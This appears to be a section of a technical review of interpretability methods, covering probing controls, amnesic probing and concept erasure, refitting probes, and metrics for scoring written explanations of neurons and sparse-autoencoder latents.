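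For RoBERTa, too, conditional probing changed the result. It showed that information about parts of speech persists into deeper layers when it depends on context, and that only the part already available in the word vectors fades. Baselined probing had suggested that information about parts of speech fades in later layers.

### Position and content in chains of thought

Barez and colleagues recommend reporting results on control tasks, using the simplest probe that works, and considering description length. They see probes mainly as a source of hypotheses to test by intervention, for example by removing the property from the activations. Researchers still use control tasks but have had to adapt them to properties that have little to do with word types.

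In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied the reasoning steps that language models write before an answer. They ran LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 9,120 questions from 25 tasks. For each token in the reasoning, they copied the activations at one layer into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activations "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" if it did not. They then trained a linear probe to predict this label and tested it on questions outside its training data.

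On average, 17% of the copied activations were recovering in LLaMA and 28% in Qwen, so a probe that always predicted "failed" would have been quite accurate. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore used AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen recovering example higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and the probes averaged 0.836 for LLaMA and 0.796 for Qwen.

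Activations from early in the reasoning are labelled "recovering" more often than later ones. A probe could therefore predict the label by detecting how far into the reasoning a token is, without using any information about the solution. Mehrafarin and Konstas designed two controls to test for this.

The origin control assigns one random label to all tokens at the same position, just as Hewitt and Liang assigned one to all occurrences of the same word. For example, the 40th token might be labeled "recovering" in every question. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying positions. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among tokens at the same position. If 30% of the 40th tokens were labeled "recovering", 30% still are, but in different questions. A probe can then succeed only by learning how often tokens at each position are labeled "recovering".

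| Measure | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| AUROC, origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| AUROC, within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity against within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

These selectivities are differences in AUROC, so they aren't comparable with Hewitt and Liang's differences in accuracy. The within-position control is more informative because it preserves the positional pattern that a probe might exploit. That pattern alone gives an AUROC only slightly above 0.5, so position explains little of the probes' success.

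Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of model and task, but some of the results behind the averages were weak. On Causal Judgement, a set of questions about what caused an event, the Qwen probe had an AUROC of only 0.524. Its selectivity was 0.042 against the within-position control and −0.021 against the origin control.

Neither control rules out that the probes partly detect easy questions. Some questions probably have many more recovering tokens than others, and shuffling labels across questions removes this difference. A probe that recognised only the type of question could therefore have high within-position selectivity. Shuffling the labels within each question, so that each keeps its own share of recovering tokens, would test for this.

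## Whether the network uses what a probe can read

A probe can read a property accurately, and pass every control for memorisation, even if the network does not use that property. A property is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations. The network uses the property if changing only how a layer represents it would change the output.

A small constructed network illustrates the difference between what a probe can read and what the network uses. Its input has two properties, y and z, each either 1 or −1, and one of its layers has three units.

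| Unit | Activation | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| u1 | y | The output is the sign of u1 |
| u2 | 3y | None |
| u3 | 2z | None |

Linear probes can read both properties perfectly, although the output depends only on y. Even the probe for y may rely mostly on u2, which has no effect on the output.

### Properties that are useless for the task

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether real networks also encode properties that don't help with their task. Their networks learned to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept only the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and couldn't help with the task. They trained one network on these pairs and another on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then trained probes to tell past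 from present tense in other sentences. They repeated this with pairs whose subjects were all singular, and again with pairs whose objects were all singular. The words that reveal each property differed between the probe's training and test data, so memorising them couldn't help.

The table gives probe accuracy for a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

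| Property | Ordinary data | Property held constant | Ordinary data, random word vectors | Property held constant, random word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Number of subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Number of object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Making the property useless hardly changed the probe's accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply when the networks began training from random word vectors instead of pretrained ones, so much of the information came from the pretrained vectors.

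This doesn't quite show that the networks ignored tense. Tense hardly varied in their training data, so there was no benefit to either using or discarding it. (Software sorted the sentences by tense, and its labels agreed with the probing dataset's only 89% of the time, so a few present-tense sentences probably got through.) Ravichander and colleagues therefore added an artificial task, in which a network determines whether two strings begin with the same letter, "a" or "b". They inserted the letter "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. The presence of "c" had no bearing on the answer, yet a probe could still detect it well above chance. Probes did worse on smaller networks, which solved the task equally well, so spare capacity may partly explain why the larger networks retained this information.

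### Amnesic probing

A more direct test is to remove a property from the activations and see what happens to the network's behaviour. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with the language model BERT:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses. For a direction $w$ of length 1, this replaces the activations $h$ with $h - (h \cdot w)\,w$.
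3. Train a new probe on what is left, remove its directions too, and repeat until a new probe does barely better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Let the network finish its computation from the altered activations, and measure how often it predicts the right word.
5. Do the same after removing an equal number of random directions.

The first three steps are called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). BERT has 768 activations per token. Before any removal, it predicted 94% of words correctly because the words were visible in the input.

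| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy, probe's directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 labels) | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 labels) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
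| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could read phrase boundaries with over 80% accuracy, but removing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Removing part-of-speech information harmed them a great deal, especially for function words. When the words were hidden from BERT, removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, and on nouns from 43% to 34%.

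Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy is not correlated with a property's importance, since the rank correlation was only about 0.09 in size (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to show this, because the correlation would have had to reach almost 0.9 to be statistically significant. The correlation also depends on how one measures the probes. Named entities have the highest probe accuracy, but always guessing "not a name" would score nearly as well. If one ranks the properties by how much the probe improves on always guessing the most common label, the correlation with the fall in word accuracy is 0.77. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because they show directly that a readable property can be unimportant.

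The result for grammatical relations is also weak, because removing 738 random directions out of 768 does nearly as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and compared INLP with two methods that change the activations less. For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the average of all other examples to the average of the examples with that label. LEACE (2023) makes the smallest change to the activations that leaves them uncorrelated with the labels. Both methods removed one direction per label, so at most 45. Each cell of the table gives word accuracy first after removing the property, then after removing random directions instead.

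| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Part of speech (45 labels) | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Part of speech (12 labels) | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties. With the other methods, targeted removal always did more harm, so BERT seems to use all three. But the drop from removing grammatical relations shrank from about 85 points to 15 or 7. Most of the original drop came from INLP destroying nearly everything in the layer.

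### Damage to other properties

Random directions control for the amount of information removed, but the probe's directions may also carry other information that the network needs. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, tested this with classifiers trained not to use a property. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". Removing negation should not have affected the classifier's accuracy, but accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data given to INLP. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier used negation.

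The same thing can happen in the small network. Suppose y and z usually agree in the training data, and the probe for z learns a weight of 0.6 on u1 and 0.8 on u3. It still reads z perfectly. When y and z are both 1, u1 is 1 and u3 is 2, and removing the probe's direction changes them to −0.32 and 0.24. The output is now wrong, although the network never used z. Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe can put weight on another property's units even when the units for its own property are enough for perfect accuracy, because the extra weight can separate the hardest examples more widely.

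Elazar and colleagues partly checked whether removing a property also destroyed other information. They gave the correct labels back to the network as extra inputs and retrained its output layer. Word accuracy recovered to over 92% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%. Removing grammatical relations must therefore have destroyed other information too.

### Refitting the probe

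Many researchers remove only the one direction that a probe found. They take a large drop in performance as evidence that the network needs the property, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that removing the direction removes the property. Jiang (2026) tested this assumption in *Refit the Probe* by training a new probe on the altered activations.

Each network had learned one of three tasks: parity (whether a string so far contains an odd number of 1s), the combined effect of a series of shuffles of three objects, or how deeply a position is nested in brackets. There were five network designs, each with four layers of 128 activations, and four training runs per design and task. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's. Removing the direction did not remove the property on any of the tasks, but it reduced the networks'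 accuracy by close to a third on the bracket task and by at most 5% on the other two.

This can happen in the small network if researchers rescale activations before training the probe so that every unit varies equally, as they often do. The probe for y then gives u1 and u2 equal weights, which become 1 and 1/3 on the original scale. When y is 1, removing this direction changes u1 from 1 to −0.8 and u2 from 3 to 2.4. The output is now always wrong, but a new probe can still read y perfectly. If the output had depended on u2 instead, the same ablation would not have changed it. Removing one direction would have made y unreadable only if that direction had matched the difference between the average activations for the two values of y.

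Jiang then used INLP to remove up to 100 directions. The drops below are fractions of the network's advantage over guessing, so a drop of 1 means its performance fell to chance.

| Task and network | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy | Chance | Drop, probe's directions | Drop, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
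| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Shuffles, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Shuffles, transformer | 96 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.59 |

Mamba, Mamba-2 and LSTM are recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time. On parity and shuffles, the drop was at least 0.78 for nine of the ten combinations of task and design, although removing one direction had almost no effect. On brackets, 100 directions make up most of the layer, so removing random ones is destructive too. When only 32 directions were removed, the transformer's drop was 0.83, compared with 0.04 for 32 random directions.

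Jiang concludes that the networks need these representations. But for 12 of the 15 combinations, INLP reached the limit of 100 directions before the probe fell to chance. The LSTM lost nearly all of its ability to compute parity even though a new probe could still read parity with 86% accuracy, so by Jiang's own standard the experiment did not test whether the network needs the representation. This problem affects the two Mamba-2 results much less.

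Removing 23 directions from one of the Mamba networks left a new probe with 51% accuracy on parity, yet the network still solved the task. The removal was at the last of its four layers, so there was little computation left to recover the answer. Perhaps the network stored parity in a form that linear probes can't read, or the probes missed a direction.

Jiang also found that the layer where a property is easiest to read may not be the layer where the network is most sensitive to losing the probe's direction. In a larger pretrained Mamba with 24 layers, the probe for bracket depth was most accurate in the last layer (99%), but removing its direction there caused a drop of 0.7 points, compared with 46 points four layers earlier.

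### What each outcome supports

If a probe can't read a property at a layer, it identifies nothing to ablate. The probe's failure is evidence that the network doesn't use the property at that layer, but only if the probe could have read the form in which the network would store it. If the probe can read the property, the conclusion depends on how the network behaves after the ablation and whether a new probe trained then can still read the property.

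| | Behaviour changes more than with random directions | Behaviour doesn't change |
|---|---|---|
| **New probe still reads the property** | The network uses something in the removed directions, but may not need the property | No conclusion, since the network may use a remaining copy |
| **New probe can't read the property** | The network probably uses the property, unless the ablation also damaged others | The network doesn't need the property at this layer in a form that the probe can read |

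Jiang argues that a drop is uninformative if a new probe still succeeds. In that case the drop doesn't show whether the network needs the property, but it can still be evidence that the network uses it. In the small network, removing u1 breaks the output because the network uses that copy of y, even though another copy remains in u2.

Networks often store redundant copies of the same information. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, estimated how much BERT's activations reveal about a word's depth in the grammatical tree of its sentence. The first half of the activations contained 2.2 nats of information (a nat is about 1.4 bits), the second half 2.6, and both together only 2.7. They then trained probes with random inputs switched off, which forced the probes to use every copy, and edited the activations until these probes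 read a different sentence structure. The edits changed the answers of a question-answering version of BERT, where tests with earlier probes had found no effect.

Even when a network uses some of what a probe reads, it may ignore the rest. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, a language model instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into latents. Of the 100 latents closest to the probe's direction, only 12 were among the 100 that most affected the answer, as estimated from its gradient. Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both measures flipped 13% of answers, compared with 6% for latents that ranked high only for closeness to the probe and 1% for random ones. Some difference was inevitable because the 16 were chosen partly for their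 estimated effect on the answer.

A new probe can also help show whether an ablation damaged other properties. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) trained separate probes for the property they wanted to change and for one they wanted to preserve. They scored how completely the first property changed from 0 to 1. After complete removal of a property with two values, the probe should give each value a probability of 0.5, while probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 would score 0.4. When they used INLP to remove whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural from BERT's last layer, completeness was only 0.33, and the score for preserving the number of another noun was 0.78. Using the same kind of probe to push the activations towards the opposite value scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for preservation. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal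 does badly because every real sentence's subject has a number, so it is unclear what the activations should look like without one.

If erasing a property makes a new probe fail but doesn't change behaviour, later layers may have rebuilt the property. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of how spread out an object is from the output of one block of layers. A new linear probe then explained none of the variation in the measure. After the attention step of the next block, a probe explained 90.9% of the variation, compared with 91.2% without the erasure. The attention step may have recovered the measure from information that linear probes couldn't read.

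*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) reduces this ambiguity by using a task that requires the property. To choose between "goes" and "go", BERT must use the number of the subject. If it still chooses correctly after an ablation, the researcher has removed an encoding that BERT doesn't need, and has to look for another. Lasri and colleagues found that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number, but a different one for nouns than for verbs.

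## Scoring written explanations of units

Network Dissection matches units to labels from a fixed list, but researchers often describe a unit with a written explanation, such as "fires on legal terms". To score the explanation, a person or a language model uses it to predict where the unit is active, and the researcher compares the predictions with the real activations. The resulting explanation score depends heavily on the test inputs and the formula used for the comparison.

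### Human ratings

The simplest method, which Bau and colleagues used to check their labels, is to have people judge whether a description fits the inputs that activate a unit most. If raters see 15 passages that strongly activate a unit and find legal terms in 12 of them, "fires on legal terms" scores 0.8. This takes little work because nobody has to read the far more numerous passages that leave the unit inactive. For the same reason, a description as broad as "fires on words" would get a perfect score.

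### Simulating activations

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, replaced the raters with GPT-4 and described 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, explain the procedure:

1. Run 50,000 passages through GPT-2 XL and find the 20 that activate the neuron most.
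2. Show GPT-4 these passages with the activation on each token, and have it write a short description.
3. Give only the description to another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, which predicts the neuron's activation on every token of the test passages.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted activations $\hat{a}_t$ and the real ones $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

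Suppose a neuron's activations on "The judge read the verdict" are 0, 6, 0, 0 and 9. A simulator given the explanation "legal terms" might predict 0, 8, 0, 0 and 8, which gives a correlation of 0.97. If it also predicted 8 for "read", the correlation would fall to 0.65. Doubling every prediction or adding a constant would not change the correlation, so the simulator only has to predict the pattern of activations, not their absolute sizes.

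Most neurons are active so rarely that a small random sample of text may not activate them at all. Bills and colleagues therefore also used top-and-random sampling, in which half of the test passages are those that activate the neuron most and half are random.

Over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but according to OpenAI's summary of the work, the vast majority scored poorly. The average in layer 10 was 0.147. A neuron with several unrelated meanings may have no accurate short description, so a low score doesn't always mean that GPT-4 missed something. Bills and colleagues also searched layer 10 for directions that are easier to describe, by alternately describing a direction and adjusting it to fit the simulated activations better. These directions averaged 0.718, but the search optimised the score itself, so part of the improvement may come from exploiting the score's weaknesses.

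### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that a description should above all distinguish the contexts that activate a unit from those that don't. SAE latents are inactive on nearly all text, so predicting the exact strength of each activation matters less. The paper introduces two simpler tests that use a language model as the scorer.

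In detection, the scorer reads the description and a passage, then answers whether the latent is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some of the passage's tokens are marked, and the scorer answers whether the marked tokens fit the description. The usual summary is balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's accuracy on active passages and on inactive ones. A scorer that accepts 80 of 100 active passages and rejects 90 of 100 inactive ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.85.

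EleutherAI, the research group that developed these tests, gives the example of a latent that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Paulo and colleagues note that a description that names the right tokens but ignores their context can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection, so they recommend using both tests.

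They also tried two scores that need less computation. Surprisal measures whether the description helps a language model predict passages that activate the unit. The embedding score uses a small model to turn the description and the passage into lists of numbers, then measures how similar the lists are. They compared all five scores with human judgement by having people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted particular passages, on a scale from 1 to 4.

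| Score | Estimated cost for 100,000 latents | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | Not given | 0.34 |
| Embedding | $50 | 0.32 |

The costs for fuzzing, simulation and detection assume that Llama 70b does the scoring. By these figures, detection and fuzzing are roughly 5 to 30 times cheaper than simulation, whereas *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* puts the saving at about 150-fold. The human ratings are a useful check but not a ground truth, because a rater who judges a description against a few passages can easily miss that it is too broad.

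Paulo and colleagues also found that descriptions based only on the passages that activate a latent most were concise and good at excluding inactive text, but missed many of the weaker activations. They tested each description on ten passages from every tenth of the latent's activation range. A test that used only the top passages would not have shown this problem.

Language models seem to be reasonable substitutes for human scorers. In *C$^{2}$R* (2026), three people repeated the scoring of 30 latents, and GPT-5-mini matched 97.3% of their predictions. The correlation between the human and model scores was lower, at 0.74. Each latent had about 15 predictions, so one disagreement can noticeably change its score.

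### Weak descriptions with high scores

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested 300 of the descriptions that Bills and colleagues had scored at 0.8 or higher. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fit the description and put them into sentences. The test also included real sentences in which the neuron was active, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the activating words fit the description.

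Only 64% of the words that fit a description activated the neuron (precision), and 50% of the words that activated the neuron fit the description (recall). The mean F1 was 0.56. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

The study counted any activation above zero as active. This probably lowered recall, because it included weak activations that a description of the top 20 passages was unlikely to cover. It also made high precision easier to reach, so the 64% precision is, if anything, higher than a stricter cut-off would give. The correlation between F1 and the original score was −0.1. This is weaker evidence against the original score than it seems, because every neuron in the test had scored at least 0.8, so the scores varied little.

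A poor description can score so well because of top-and-random sampling. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The original test used five top passages and five random ones. All the top passages contain "2000", so the mistake shows up only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 does, the chance of seeing the mistake is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%, so the description will almost always get a perfect score although half of it is wrong.

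Vague wording also makes explanations difficult to score. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". "Related food items" could include all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza, so the score partly depends on how the scorer interprets the phrase.

### One vector for the unit and one for the concept

Oikarinen and colleagues showed that nearly all of these evaluations have the same form, which they call NeuronEval. The activation vector $a_k$ lists unit $k$'s activation on every input, and the concept vector $c_t$ lists how strongly description $t$ applies to each of those inputs. An explanation's score is a function of these two vectors, $s(a_k, c_t)$.

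For human ratings of top examples, the concept vector comes from the raters, and the score is

$$\text{recall} = \frac{B(a_k) \cdot B(c_t)}{\lVert B(a_k) \rVert_1}$$

where $B$ turns each entry into 0 or 1. The top line counts the active inputs that fit the description, and the bottom line counts all active inputs. In simulation, the concept vector holds the language model's predictions and the function is correlation. In Network Dissection, the vector comes from outlined images and the function is IoU.

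The "pets" unit from the earlier example is active on the first three of six pictures (dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo), so its activation vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). In the table, recall is the share of active cases that contain the concept, and precision is the share of concept cases that activate the unit.

| Description | Concept vector | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
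| Dog | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 2/3 | 2/2 | 2/3 | 0.71 |
| Cat | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 1/1 | 1/3 | 0.45 |
| Pet | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1 |
| Animal | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 3/3 | 3/6 | 3/6 | Undefined |

As before, recall and precision each give a perfect score to some wrong description, but IoU does not. Correlation also picks out "pet", although it is undefined for "animal" because the vector for that description is constant.

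### Missing and extra labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests that any metric should pass. Both start with a concept vector that describes a unit well and make it worse:

- **Missing labels:** delete each positive label with a probability of one half. The description is now too narrow.
- **Extra labels:** add positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many. The description is now too broad.

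A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues used real units from image and language models, as well as simulated units whose activity matches the concept exactly. The simulated units ranged from active on half of all inputs to active on one in 10,000.

Among the 18 metrics, AUC is another name for AUROC, and here it measures how well the concept values separate active inputs from inactive ones. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off varies. The "inverse" metrics swap the roles of unit and concept. MAD is the unit's mean activation on inputs with the concept minus its mean activation on inputs without it. WPMI compares how well a description fits the active inputs with how well it fits inputs in general. Spearman correlation uses ranks instead of values.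 Each cell gives the percentage of units whose score fell.

| Metric | Missing labels, real units | Missing labels, ideal units | Extra labels, real units | Extra labels, ideal units | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 100 | 99.3 | 100 | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | Yes |
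| IoU | 93.6 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | Yes |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99.2 | 100 | 95.6 | 89.5 | Borderline |
| WPMI | 95.9 | 100 | 58.8 | 100 | Borderline |
| Recall | 98.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7 | 100 | 53.7 | 60 | No |
| AUC | 95.0 | 100 | 59.2 | 60 | No |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8 | 100 | 60.3 | 43.6 | No |
| Precision | 45.7 | 0 | 99.8 | 100 | No |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2 | 60 | 99.5 | 100 | No |
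| Inverse AUC | 52.8 | 60 | 100 | 100 | No |
| MAD | 59.8 | 60 | 99.3 | 100 | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 60 | 70.4 | 69.7 | No |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1 | 67.2 | 49.2 | 44.1 | No |
| Spearman, top-and-random | 80.0 | 100 | 59.8 | 19.7 | No |

Only correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU pass.

A description that is too broad usually names a wider category, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test on an ImageNet classifier with real categories instead of random labels. For example, they replaced a breed of dog with a wider group. IoU still fell for 99.8% of neurons. Balanced accuracy fell for 64.5%, up from 0% with random labels, but still failed the test.

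Some methods generate new inputs from the description, such as pictures of dogs, and treat a set of ordinary inputs as examples without the concept. Some labels will inevitably be missing, because some of the ordinary pictures will also show dogs. Inverse AUC and MAD suit this kind of data because missing labels hardly affect them, but for the same reason they can't be used to detect descriptions that are too narrow.

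### Why rare units cause failures

Most of the failures occur when a unit is active on few inputs. Suppose a unit is active on 10 of 1,000 inputs, and a perfect description fits exactly those 10. The extra-labels test adds 10 wrong labels, so 20 inputs are now labeled. Accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.99, because the description is still correct for the other 990 inputs. IoU falls to 10/20, or 0.5.

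Balanced accuracy is hardly better than accuracy here. The description still fits all 10 active inputs and correctly excludes 980 of the 990 inactive ones, so it scores 0.995. Detection and fuzzing normally use balanced accuracy, so if the inactive passages are random, a description can cover twice as many cases as it should and still get an almost perfect score. Including inactive passages that resemble the active ones would make the test stricter, and Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of inactive examples needs more work.

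The table shows how much the extra labels lower four scores for an ideal unit, with every score rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Share of inputs that activate the unit | Accuracy | IoU | Correlation | Correlation, top-and-random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.029 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.500 | 0.148 | 0.003 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.147 | 0.0002 |

Correlation detects the extra labels even when the unit rarely activates, unless half of the test inputs come from the top activations. Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 inputs from the top activations and 25 at random. The top inputs all fit the description, so only the random ones can reveal a wrong label. If 1% of inputs have a wrong label, the chance that the 25 random inputs include at least one of them is $1 - 0.99^{25}$, or 22%. In the simulation, the score fell in 22.6% of trials. This sampling makes correlation behave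 much like recall.

Researchers can sample informative inputs more often without this bias if they adjust the weights in the score. In importance sampling, an input that is ten times as likely to enter the sample gets a tenth of the weight. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) applied this method to human ratings of image units. It needed about a thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling to reach a similar error in the correlation. The final study used three raters and 180 inputs per neuron, at about $2.20 for each description. According to the supplement, the expected error in the correlation was still 20–25%, so small differences in score between descriptions mean little.

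### Neurons with a known function

A metric could pass both tests and still be poor at finding the right description. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore tested the metrics mainly on neurons in the last layer of classifiers, where training gives each neuron a known class. They scored every neuron with every candidate description and checked whether correct pairs scored higher than incorrect ones. A metric gets 1 if it ranks the pairs perfectly and about 0 if it does no better than guessing.

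| Metric | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | 0.841 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 0.809 |
| Precision | 0.804 |
| Recall | 0.672 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.661 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.085 |

The five metrics that passed the label tests rank highest, but F1 and IoU are only slightly ahead of two that failed. Correlation probably does better than IoU because it uses the full range of activations, whereas IoU needs a cut-off that can't suit every neuron. Changing only the sampling lowers correlation from first place to below recall. These results may not apply to hidden units, which are not trained to match labels.

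Passing both label tests is necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity passes both, yet it depends on a unit's average activation. The "pets" unit scores 1 for "pet" and 0.71 for "animal". If every activation increases by 1, the vector becomes (2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1), and the scores change to 0.89 for "pet" and 0.95 for "animal". The wrong description now scores higher, although the unit separates pets from other animals just as well as before. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to the activations in a bird classifier, cosine similarity's result fell from 0.90 to 0.04, according to their table, and no other metric changed. Correlation avoids the problem by subtracting each vector's average first.

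### Scores that ignore the description

Even a sound formula is of little use if a scorer can predict the answers without reading the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found this was possible with the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website about SAE latents. For 500 random latents, the activation was strongest on the middle token in 91.3% of the active passages. A rule that accepts a passage whenever its middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that had read the descriptions reached 0.838.

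Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. If the marks in inactive passages were instead in random positions, the rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. But a rule that uses only the number of marks, not their positions, scored 0.969.

OpenAI's simulation data has a similar flaw. Its files list the top passages first, and a rule that predicts activity throughout the first five passages had a correlation of 0.227 with the real activations of 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

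Chen found no sign that language models use the shortcut in the data, though only 16 fuzzing items per scorer could have revealed this. On ordinary text cut at random places, one commercial model had a correlation of 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them among latents, so the descriptions do contain real information. Chen recommends always reporting a score beside that of the best rule that ignores the description, which seems sensible because the comparison takes almost no effort. The comparison would not settle what a good score means, though, because SAEs trained on networks with random weights can also score well.

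Another problem is that the rankings are unstable, as *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found. It measured stability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. A value of 1 means that latents keep the same scores, and values below 0.5 count as poor. These are the results for latents from Pythia-160M, a small language model.

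| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of active passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Choosing different passages was enough to make the simulation scores of individual latents almost meaningless, although averages over many latents stayed fairly stable. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' comparison, but it was the least consistent score when only the wording changed.

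### What a unit does to the output

All of these scores concern what activates a unit. The same description can fit units with very different effects. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that is active on full stops might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might help the network count sentences.

Bills and colleagues also proposed an ablation score, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the network's output changes:

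$$1 - \frac{\text{change in output with simulated activations}}{\text{change in output with the average activation}}$$

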